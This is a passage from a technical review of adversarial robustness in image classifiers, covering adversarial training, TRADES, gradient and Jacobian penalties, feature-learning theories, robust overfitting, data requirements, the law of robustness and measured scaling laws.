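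Adding layers reversed the result at small budgets, with attack success at 1/255 falling until the differential networks were more robust than ordinary ones. At 4/255, attacks nearly always succeeded on both. The proposed explanation is that each layer cancels some of the perturbation. If a layer multiplies a perturbation by at most L, and cancellation reduces this by an average factor a, then D layers multiply it by at most (aL)^D, compared with M^D for ordinary attention with a per-layer bound M. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the two bounds cross at some depth, but whichever of aL and M is smaller gives the lower bound at every depth. The reversal therefore still lacks an explanation.

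CLIP and a version of it with differential attention showed the same weakness on a data set with 80 object categories, but the difference was small on ImageNet. Adversarial training with small perturbations lowered attack success, so the architecture alone does not determine how fragile these models are.

### Where do width and depth help?

In a residual network, the image gets smaller from one stage to the next, and the number of channels (features per position) usually doubles. The number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of the number of channels, so in a network with three equally deep stages, the last holds about three quarters of the weights (16/21).

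Much of a network's capacity may not help robustness. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang et al., 2021) varied the depth and width of the stages under adversarial training. Reducing capacity in the last stage improved robustness, and for a fixed number of weights, some ways of distributing them across stages were clearly better than others. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu et al., 2022) used similar experiments to derive a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. Its networks, which also use a redesigned block, reached 61.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without extra data, with about half as many weights as comparable networks.

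Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile conflicting advice on architecture in *Robust Principles*. They recommend keeping depth and width within a certain range and starting with ordinary convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate patches. For the blocks, they recommend smooth activations without learned parameters and squeeze-and-excitation, a module that rescales each channel by a factor computed from the whole image. These choices raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1 to 3 points on the CIFAR data sets and by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet.

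The components also interact. Singla and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network with SiLU matched a ReLU network almost four times as wide, with about 14 times as many weights. The advantage disappeared at the largest widths, so a ranking of activations at one size may not hold at another. However, Yu and colleagues found the same best range of curvature in both networks they compared.

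Huang, Wang and colleagues give a theoretical analysis of their finding, but the mechanisms in the earlier sections would not have predicted it. Superposition suggests that narrowing the last stage would reduce robustness, because the same features would have fewer dimensions and should overlap more. The growth in deep-layer features that Bereska and colleagues measured also suggests this. The theorems on implicit bias don't cover stages, because their networks have a single hidden layer.

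## What does changing the loss change inside the network?

Adversarial training keeps the architecture, the photographs and usually the cross-entropy loss. The only change is that it computes the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image. For a linear classifier, we can work out exactly what this adds.

### A smaller margin

Take two classes labelled y = +1 and −1 and a linear score s(x) = w·x + b. The margin of an example is m = y·s(x), and its logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). The best ℓ∞ attack moves the score by ε‖w‖₁ against the label, so the worst-case loss is

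log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

The margin shrinks by the same amount for every image. Scaling up w enlarges the margins and this reduction by the same factor, so the only lasting way to offset it is to reach similar margins with a smaller ‖w‖₁. This means relying less on faint differences spread over many pixels.

For a deep network there is no exact formula, but there is an approximation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, treat the loss as linear near the image. The worst perturbation then raises it to about

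L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖*

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ‖·‖* is the dual norm, which is the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ attacker and the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attacker. So for small budgets, adversarial training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on steep gradients. If half of each batch is unperturbed, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' original version, the penalty is half as strong.

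The approximation tends to understate how much the attack raises the loss, because the logistic loss curves upwards. In the linear CIFAR-10 example, where ε‖w‖₁ was 0.96, an image with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.049. The attack raises this to 0.122, while the approximation gives 0.094.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that, before training, the gradients of almost all standard feedforward networks grow with the number of inputs, d. The usual random starting weights have a typical size of 1/√d, so their absolute values add up to roughly √d, and the gradient's absolute values add up the same way. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which makes the starting gradient about seven times as large. In their experiments this dependence on input size remained after training and disappeared only under strong regularisation.

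### Can a gradient penalty replace the attack?

If the first-order formula were accurate, penalising the gradient on unaltered images could replace the attack during training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tried this on ImageNet with a Swin transformer in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
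|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieves more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training using 63% of the computing time. The gap in robust accuracy widens from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the perturbation budget grows, as we would expect, because the penalty relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the image.

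The result depends on the activation function. With a ResNet-50, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training when the network used GELU. With ReLU, clean accuracy collapsed and robust accuracy barely rose. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient can jump at the boundary between pieces, so a small gradient at the image doesn't guarantee a small gradient in the next piece.

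Penalising the gradient of the loss has another weakness. That gradient is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇ₓzₖ, where zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, every factor pₖ − yₖ is nearly zero, so the penalty is nearly zero too, however steeply the logits change with the input. The same effect stalls PGD on overconfident networks. Jacobian regularisation avoids this problem by penalising the Jacobian J, the matrix of the gradients of all the logits.

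Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, link J to the distance from the boundary. To first order, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that lets class k overtake the correct class c has length

(z_c − z_k) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_k‖₂

The length in the denominator is at most √2 times ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore at least the smallest gap between logits divided by √2·‖J‖_F. Shrinking J helps only if the gap doesn't shrink with it, so the method keeps the cross-entropy term. The tests used older attacks, so the reported robustness may be too high.

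Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, bound the first-order loss under an ℓ∞ attack by L(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J. The bound replaces each |pₖ − yₖ| by its largest possible value, 1. For an image with ten classes and a probability of 0.9 on the right one, those factors add up to only 0.2, so if the rows of J are equally large, the ε term is at least 50 times too big. They therefore add an adjustable weight in front of the penalty. They also bound how much worse the penalised loss, though not the robust loss itself, can be on new data than on the training set. Their experiments use only MNIST. On the harder CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet datasets, *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) reports better accuracy, both clean and under PGD, from penalising another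 norm of J.

### TRADES: one term for accuracy, one for robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. An input counts as a robust error either because the classifier already gets it wrong or because it is right but has the decision boundary within ε, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

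The robust network of Mądry and colleagues on RobustBench has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%, compared with 5.2% and 94.8% for the standard network.

Neither error is differentiable, so training needs substitutes. For two classes, let f(x) be the score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ be a decreasing, non-negative loss with φ(0) ≥ 1.

1. A suitable φ(y·f(x)), such as the logistic loss, controls the natural error.
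2. If x counts towards the boundary error, some x′ within the budget has a score of the opposite sign or zero, so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0.
3. Then φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least φ(0), and so at least 1, for any λ > 0.
4. The boundary error is therefore at most the average, over the data, of the largest φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) within the budget.

With many classes the training loss, called TRADES, becomes

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

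where L is cross-entropy. This step is a heuristic, and it moves λ from inside the loss to a weight in front of it. The second term never uses the label. It asks only that the network give x′ the same answer as x, even if that answer is wrong. It is smallest at x′ = x, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to begin from a slightly noisy copy of the image. For small perturbations, the term grows with the square of the change in the logits, which makes it another penalty on the Jacobian.

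Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. On a larger network with a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under the same attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0%, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

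To show that natural and robust error can conflict, the paper divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The perfect classifier has no natural error but 100% robust error, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% of both. In this example, a perturbation within the budget can change the correct label, so the perfect classifier's failures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. In the data set of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict arises because small perturbations can reverse some of the evidence for the correct label.

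### How adversarial training reverses a race between features

A network could learn a flatter function by relying less on the same features or by using different ones. Li and Li proved that in their model, the network switches features. An image consists of P patches, and each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, all at right angles. Each patch contains either α·u or β·v, plus noise. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ear, and the non-robust one is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture.

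In the simulation, one patch has α = 2 and the other fifteen have β = 1. The attacker may change each number by up to ε = 1.2, which is enough to replace v with another class's v but not enough to erase u.

The network has one hidden layer of filters that it applies to every patch. Near the start of training, each filter for a class is roughly A·u + B·v, with A and B small. The activation function is cubic near zero, so its slope is proportional to the square of its input. This gives the growth rates:

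- A grows in proportion to A² times the sum of α³ over the robust patches, which is 8.
- B grows in proportion to B² times the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches, which is 15.

This kind of growth accelerates so sharply that a small lead determines whether A or B takes off first. If A and B start equal, A has only about doubled by the time B takes off. Both growth rates contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Once the network classifies well using v, this factor is almost zero and A stops growing. Li and Li proved that the resulting network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and nearly zero robust accuracy. The successful attack doesn't depend on the weights, so it transfers to any network trained on the same data.

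Adversarial training multiplies the growth rates of A and B by about (1 − r)³, where r is the share of the feature that the attack removes.

1. At first the weights are small, so the attack, a single gradient step whose size depends on the gradient, is weak. B leads, as in standard training.
2. Once B is large enough, the attack removes v completely. Its growth factor falls to zero and B stops.
3. The attack can never remove more than 1.2/2 = 60% of u. The growth factor for A stays above 0.4³ = 0.064, so A keeps growing slowly and eventually dominates.

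In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose. The delay may be specific to this attack. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so it can use the full perturbation budget even while the weights are small, and would probably suppress v from the start.

Li and Li also looked for the same switch on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They built a robust and a non-robust version of each data set, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tracked accuracy on both during training. Networks with standard training were more accurate on the non-robust version, and adversarial training moved the advantage toward the robust version. The test is partly circular, because the non-robust images came from a network with standard training, so another such network should do well on them.

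### Cleaner versions of the same features?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, reached a different picture with different data. Each input is a sum of about k patterns from a dictionary of d patterns M₁, …, M_d, all at right angles, plus noise. The label is the sign of w*·z, where z lists how strongly each pattern is present and the entries of w* have similar sizes. Up to constants, standard training of a two-layer ReLU network produces neurons of the form

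Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ᵢ Mᵢ

where the sum runs over the other patterns. The first part is a pure, robust feature. The second is a faint blend of everything else, which they call a dense mixture.

Gradient descent creates the blend. Each step moves a neuron towards the average of y·x over the examples that activate it. Because y is the sign of w*·z, each example pushes the neuron in the direction Σ w*ᵢ Mᵢ or not at all. Ordinary inputs contain only a few patterns, so the blend hardly responds to them and training does not remove it. An attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, which moves the blend about √d times as much as an ordinary input of the same length, or 55 times for d = 3,072.

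Unlimited data and weight decay do not remove the blend of patterns in each neuron, and a network that starts from the pure patterns will still acquire it. Superposition isn't the cause, since the patterns are at right angles. Adversarial training removes the blend and changes each neuron only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that training against one-step attacks is enough to make the network robust to every attack of the same size. For ℓ2 attacks, they prove the adversarially trained network robust at a radius only k^(9c) times the one at which they prove the standard network fragile, where c is a small constant. With c = 0.01 and k = 1,000, that is less than a factor of two. For ℓ∞ attacks, the factor approaches k^0.25, which is 5.6 for the same k.

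The two theories make opposite predictions about the weights. If a network switches from v to u, its filters should turn by a large angle, but if it only removes a blend, they should barely turn. Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, first with standard training and then with adversarial training. Most neurons stayed close to their earlier direction, with a cosine of roughly 0.8 or more, even though the robust accuracy of the ResNet-34 rose from 0% to over 42%. This favours purification, but small turns in 34 layers can add up to a large change in the final features. A network that starts from trained weights is also more likely to end near them.

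### Why do robust networks have sparse saliency maps?

A saliency map shows the gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel. It looks like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained ones it is mostly blank and highlights the object. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this sparsity to the dual norm in the first-order formula. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker penalizes the sum of absolute gradients. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42, so the penalty favours gradients concentrated on few pixels.

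They proved a precise version for two-layer ReLU networks and two classes. The number of examples and the width grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero together. The trained networks then converge, at least along a subsequence, to a classifier f that is as accurate as possible and, among all such classifiers, minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f)

where the complexity is the smallest weight-decay cost of any network that computes f. The theorem concerns a close relative of adversarial training that is identical to it only for certain losses. It also assumes that the data have positive density everywhere in their region, unlike photographs, which occupy a tiny part of pixel space.

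The experiments still support the mechanism. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with a larger ℓ∞ budget gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and a larger share of near-zero entries. Scaling a gradient down also produces more near-zero entries, so Lunk and colleagues also used the Hoyer index, which ignores overall size, and found the same trend. As the mechanism predicts, training against ℓ2 attacks did not raise this index. Changing the gradients may also make a network more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients on the edges in an image, without penalising their size, and it became significantly more robust.

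### What the robust loss costs

The clearest drawback is lower clean accuracy. The Swin transformer in the ImageNet experiment lost 7.0 points under adversarial training and 6.4 points with the gradient penalty. Since the second network was never trained on perturbed images, the loss of accuracy seems to come from the flatness of the function and not from the unusual training images. The theories of feature learning don't explain this loss, because both prove that adversarial training ends with nearly perfect clean accuracy when, as in their data, the robust features are sufficient.

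Robust overfitting is the other drawback. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then fell, while on the training images it kept rising. The overfitting was worse at a budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the decline typically begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate.

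One explanation for the gap between training and test performance is a shortage of data, since robust classification can need many more examples than ordinary classification. Another is the shape of the loss. A small change in the weights can switch which perturbation is worst, so the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights can jump. *PRBench* (2025) describes an analysis in which this roughness adds a term to the bound on the gap.

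Wei and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness late in training to the labels. Some robust features belong to several classes, such as the wheels that cars and trucks share. Wheels help to separate a car from a frog, but they also raise the truck logit, which the loss penalises when the label is 100% car. Early in training, learning both shared and class-specific features lowers the loss. Later, the quickest way to lower it further is to drop the wheels and rely on features unique to cars. In their measurements, the contributions of the last-layer features became more similar across classes until the most robust epoch, then less similar.

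This is a correlation, and a network that memorises its training images might show the same decline. Soft labels come closer to an intervention. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies these labels, which can give some probability to "truck". Distillation had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% in earlier work, and Wei and colleagues found that it also kept the similarity almost constant to the end of training. But soft labels also discourage extreme confidence, so the shared features may not be the reason they help.

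Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier found that networks have much smaller gradients on training images than on test images. If flatness near the training images does not carry over to new ones, we should expect robust overfitting, though this does not explain why the flatness fails to carry over.

### Is cross-entropy to blame?

In adversarial training, the attacker maximises cross-entropy and the trainer minimises it. Cross-entropy is a poor objective for the attacker because a perturbation that causes no error can have a higher loss than one that does. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and one perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 while another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Only the second perturbation causes an error, but the first has the higher loss (1.08 against 0.80), so the attacker picks it and the network trains on it instead.

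*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this mismatch is a fundamental flaw of adversarial training and a cause of robust overfitting. In its version of adversarial training, the attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while the trainer still minimises a smooth loss. It reports that robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, soft labels also reduce robust overfitting without changing the attacker's goal, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole cause.

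The main alternative to cross-entropy is squared loss, which trains the network towards fixed output values. Cross-entropy can still be lowered by making the logits larger, even after every answer is right. Neither loss is clearly more accurate. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, found squared loss as good or better on most language and speech tasks and cross-entropy slightly ahead in vision. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes a related loss, the squared distance between an image's features and a preset centre for its class. It argues that squared error is sensitive to outliers and so makes adversarial training concentrate on the perturbed images. Other work adds a smoothing term to losses in the cross-entropy family. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves that, for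 these losses, a nearly minimal training loss implies a nearly minimal robust error within the chosen class of models.

Theories of standard training suggest that changing the loss formula alone is unlikely to make a network robust. In Min and Vidal's model, switching between the common losses does not prevent feature averaging. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, any loss that falls as the margin grows pushes the network towards the dense mixture. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports results consistent with this. Replacing cross-entropy with squared loss raised robust accuracy by around 3% without lowering clean accuracy, but networks trained only on unaltered images were still far from robust.

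## How much data and how large a model does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 that resisted nearly every attack on the training images but only 47% of attacks on test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%. Since the network had enough capacity to be robust on the 50,000 training images, the problem was generalisation, and the obvious possible cause is too little training data.

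### One example is enough until someone attacks

Schmidt and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve to study how much data robustness needs. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d input values x = yθ + noise. The vector θ is the mean of class +1 and has length √d, so its entries typically have magnitude about 1. The noise in each value has standard deviation σ, which is on the order of d^(1/4).

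The simplest learner takes a single example and uses w = y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d = 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 3.7, about half of d^(1/4). This classifier is more than 99.99% accurate on new examples, because the noise in w is unrelated to the noise in a new input and the errors mostly cancel over 3,072 values. But an ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which adds the absolute values of the weights, so the noise doesn't cancel. The noise makes ‖w‖₁ about three times as large as ‖θ‖₁, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is about 2%.

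Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. In this example, seven are enough for more than 99% robust accuracy at the same ε. To keep the noise at that level in higher dimensions, n has to grow with σ², which is proportional to √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of ε²√d examples are sufficient for ε up to ¼, and that any learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d. Robust learning in this model therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, or 55 times as many at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, ignoring constants. The constants matter, since the factor in the worked example is 7, so √d is better read as a growth rate than as a forecast for CIFAR-10.

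The lower bound holds for every learner because the attacker can exploit what the learner cannot determine from the examples. In the proof, each entry of θ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1.

1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their label-weighted average, multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Call it z.
2. As far as anyone can tell from the examples, a new input of class +1 is centred at z and a new input of class −1 at −z, with the same spread.
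3. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker subtracts z from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Both classes are now centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them apart.

With few examples, the shrinking factor keeps every entry of z small enough for the attacker to cancel with a perturbation of size at most ε. More examples bring z closer to θ, whose larger entries the attacker can't cancel. The same perturbation defeats every learner trained on the same data, which is another reason adversarial examples transfer. The resulting lower bound on robust error is weak at 3,072 dimensions. With σ = 3.7 and ε as large as 1, it is about 35% after one example and almost zero after two.

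How much data robustness needs also depends on the kind of data. In a second data model, every input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not, a bit like MNIST's black and white pixels. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to MNIST networks and needed far fewer training images for the same robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not close to binary, the layer made no significant difference.

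They also trained networks on subsets of real data sets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This agrees with the theory's prediction that robustness needs more data, but the experiment does not test the √d rate, because the dimension stayed the same.

### Why do unlabelled and synthetic images help?

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which only measures whether the prediction changes under attack. The split is close to the one behind TRADES. They proved that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the Gaussian model takes almost as few labels as ordinary learning. This is because the inputs in that model vary most along θ, so unlabelled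 inputs reveal its direction, and labels are needed only to determine which end belongs to class +1.

Synthetic images can replace extra photographs when no more are available. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues took an existing diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step, which had been trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. They used it to generate images of each class and added these to adversarial training with the TRADES loss. Each run had the same number of training steps, so only the variety of the images changed. The table gives results for a medium-sized convolutional network under AutoAttack at 8/255.

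| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by nine points between the best epoch and the last. With 500,000 or more, the gap never exceeded 0.15 points. The training steps, architecture and loss were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a shortage of distinct images causes robust overfitting, at least on CIFAR-10. Soft labels and a different attack objective also reduce it without changing the images.

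The gains flatten after 500,000 images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. Training length must also play a part, because 400 epochs with 35,000 generated images each can use at most about 14 million of the 50 million. Training the same network for 2,400 epochs on 20 million generated images raised robust accuracy to 67.31%, and a larger network with 50 million reached 70.69%.

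The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so it has no information that the classifier lacked. Its images help because its architecture and training objective let it fill in the space between those photographs plausibly. An experiment on Tiny-ImageNet suggests that new photographs help more. A generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%, while one trained on the much larger ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet is drawn, raised it to 31.30%. Some of that difference may come from the training batches, which were 80% generated images in the second case and 60% in the first.

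The quality of the generated images matters too. The usual measure is FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. A million generated images with an FID of 1.8 gave 63.35% robust accuracy. A million with an FID of 35.5 gave 57.78%, which was still better than using no generated images.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra data can improve the clean accuracy of robust models, lower it, or lower it only for a while. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training consistently improves when the classifier also learns to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

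### The law of robustness

Fitting n data points usually takes about n adjustable numbers, because each point is one equation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times more. Let f be a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training points in d dimensions. If its average squared error on them is below the noise variance s² by a margin m, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

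(m/s) · √(n·d/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors, for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. For the Lipschitz constant to stay moderate as n and d grow, p has to be on the order of n·d.

A sketch with random labels of +1 and −1 shows where the product comes from.

1. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. It therefore can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. One of the two values must be rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
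2. About half the training points need that rare value, so a given function fits all n points with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Among M different functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most M·exp(−nd/L²). Some function can be expected to fit only if ln M is at least about nd/L².
4. A model with p parameters of bounded size can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again up to logarithmic factors. Hence p must be at least about nd/L².

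The bound is close to the best possible. A model can fit the data smoothly by storing all n training points and their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and placing a small bump of the right sign around each point.

For CIFAR-10, the law requires n·d = 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. A network a quarter of that size must have a Lipschitz constant at least about twice as large as one that reaches it. However, real photographs occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the effective dimension to determine the requirement. If we take 20, the higher of Salvatore and colleagues' estimates for photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, the requirement drops to 1 million parameters, which nearly every network in use exceeds. The law would then not explain why robust accuracy keeps improving up to hundreds of millions of parameters. But 20 may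 be too low, because in this theory a surface with a small radius behaves as if it had more dimensions.

Bubeck and Sellke made similar estimates and called them highly speculative. For MNIST, effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that insufficient size might be the only reason robust ImageNet models did not yet exist. Their estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension of a couple of thousand. The usual benchmark has 1.2 million training images, and one study that they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. Those two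 figures give 48 million parameters, which existing networks exceed. The prediction can move by a factor of a thousand, depending on inputs that nobody knows well.

The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of not too many groups that do. If photographs did so in all 3,072 dimensions, errors should spread much faster than Mahloujifar and colleagues measured.
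- The labels are noisy, and the model fits them better than the noise should allow. Without noise, a small smooth model might fit perfectly. For image sets with nearly clean labels, Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the hard part of the problem as noise.
- The weights are not astronomically large. With three or more layers, the law fails without this condition.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and finds that, for general distributions, a number of parameters on the order of n, the number of training examples, may be enough. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) keeps a version of the assumption and extends the law to classifiers. It finds that if a classifier fits its training data with fewer than about n·d parameters, where d is the input dimension, then either its scores change sharply with small changes in the input or its predictions have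 low confidence.

Where the law applies, a large model is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because gradient descent can still find a fragile solution, as it did in the wide networks of Vardi and colleagues. The law's size requirement also doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can prevent a model from fitting the noise, and it is also the standard remedy for robust overfitting.

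### Does a smooth fit carry over to new data?

A small Lipschitz constant protects the training points. Whether it also gives robust accuracy on new ones is a question that Bubeck and Sellke left open. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two with a short argument. Let f have Lipschitz constant L and let an attacker move inputs by up to ρ in ℓ2. The output then changes by at most Lρ, so if the average squared error on the training points is r, the error under attack is at most (√r + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an error below the noise variance s², attacked or not. The gap between robust error on new data and on training data is therefore at least

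s² − (√r + Lρ)²

For example, with s² = 0.1, r = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.04 and the robust test error is at least 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.06. A model that memorises noise smoothly therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on test data. At Lρ = 0.3 the formula does not guarantee a gap, because a model that steep may already have a high robust error on the training points.

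More and colleagues then use the gap to bound L from below. Over all smooth functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as without an attacker. This factor is 1.7 for 50,000 points in 20 dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, so the bound is almost uninformative for images. For functions with a small robust error, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither version depends on the number of parameters, and bringing it in would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The result links robust generalisation to memorising noise but not yet to model size. It covers squared error, and the paper has no experiments.

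### Measured scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size and data directly. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality, showing each image essentially once. They then fitted the test loss under attack as a function of the number of parameters N, the number of images D and the FID:

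loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. The third is the minimum loss, which only better images can lower. A straight line fitted to the same runs gives accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

Their best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. Their best generator has an FID of 1.65, and we can put these numbers into the formula.

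| Part of the loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.059 |
| Limited number of images | 0.075 |
| Imperfect images | 0.081 |
| Remainder with perfect images | 0.480 |
| Total | 0.695 |

A loss of 0.695 corresponds to 73.7% accuracy against a PGD attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about one point lower. The network, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the formula is accurate to within about a point.

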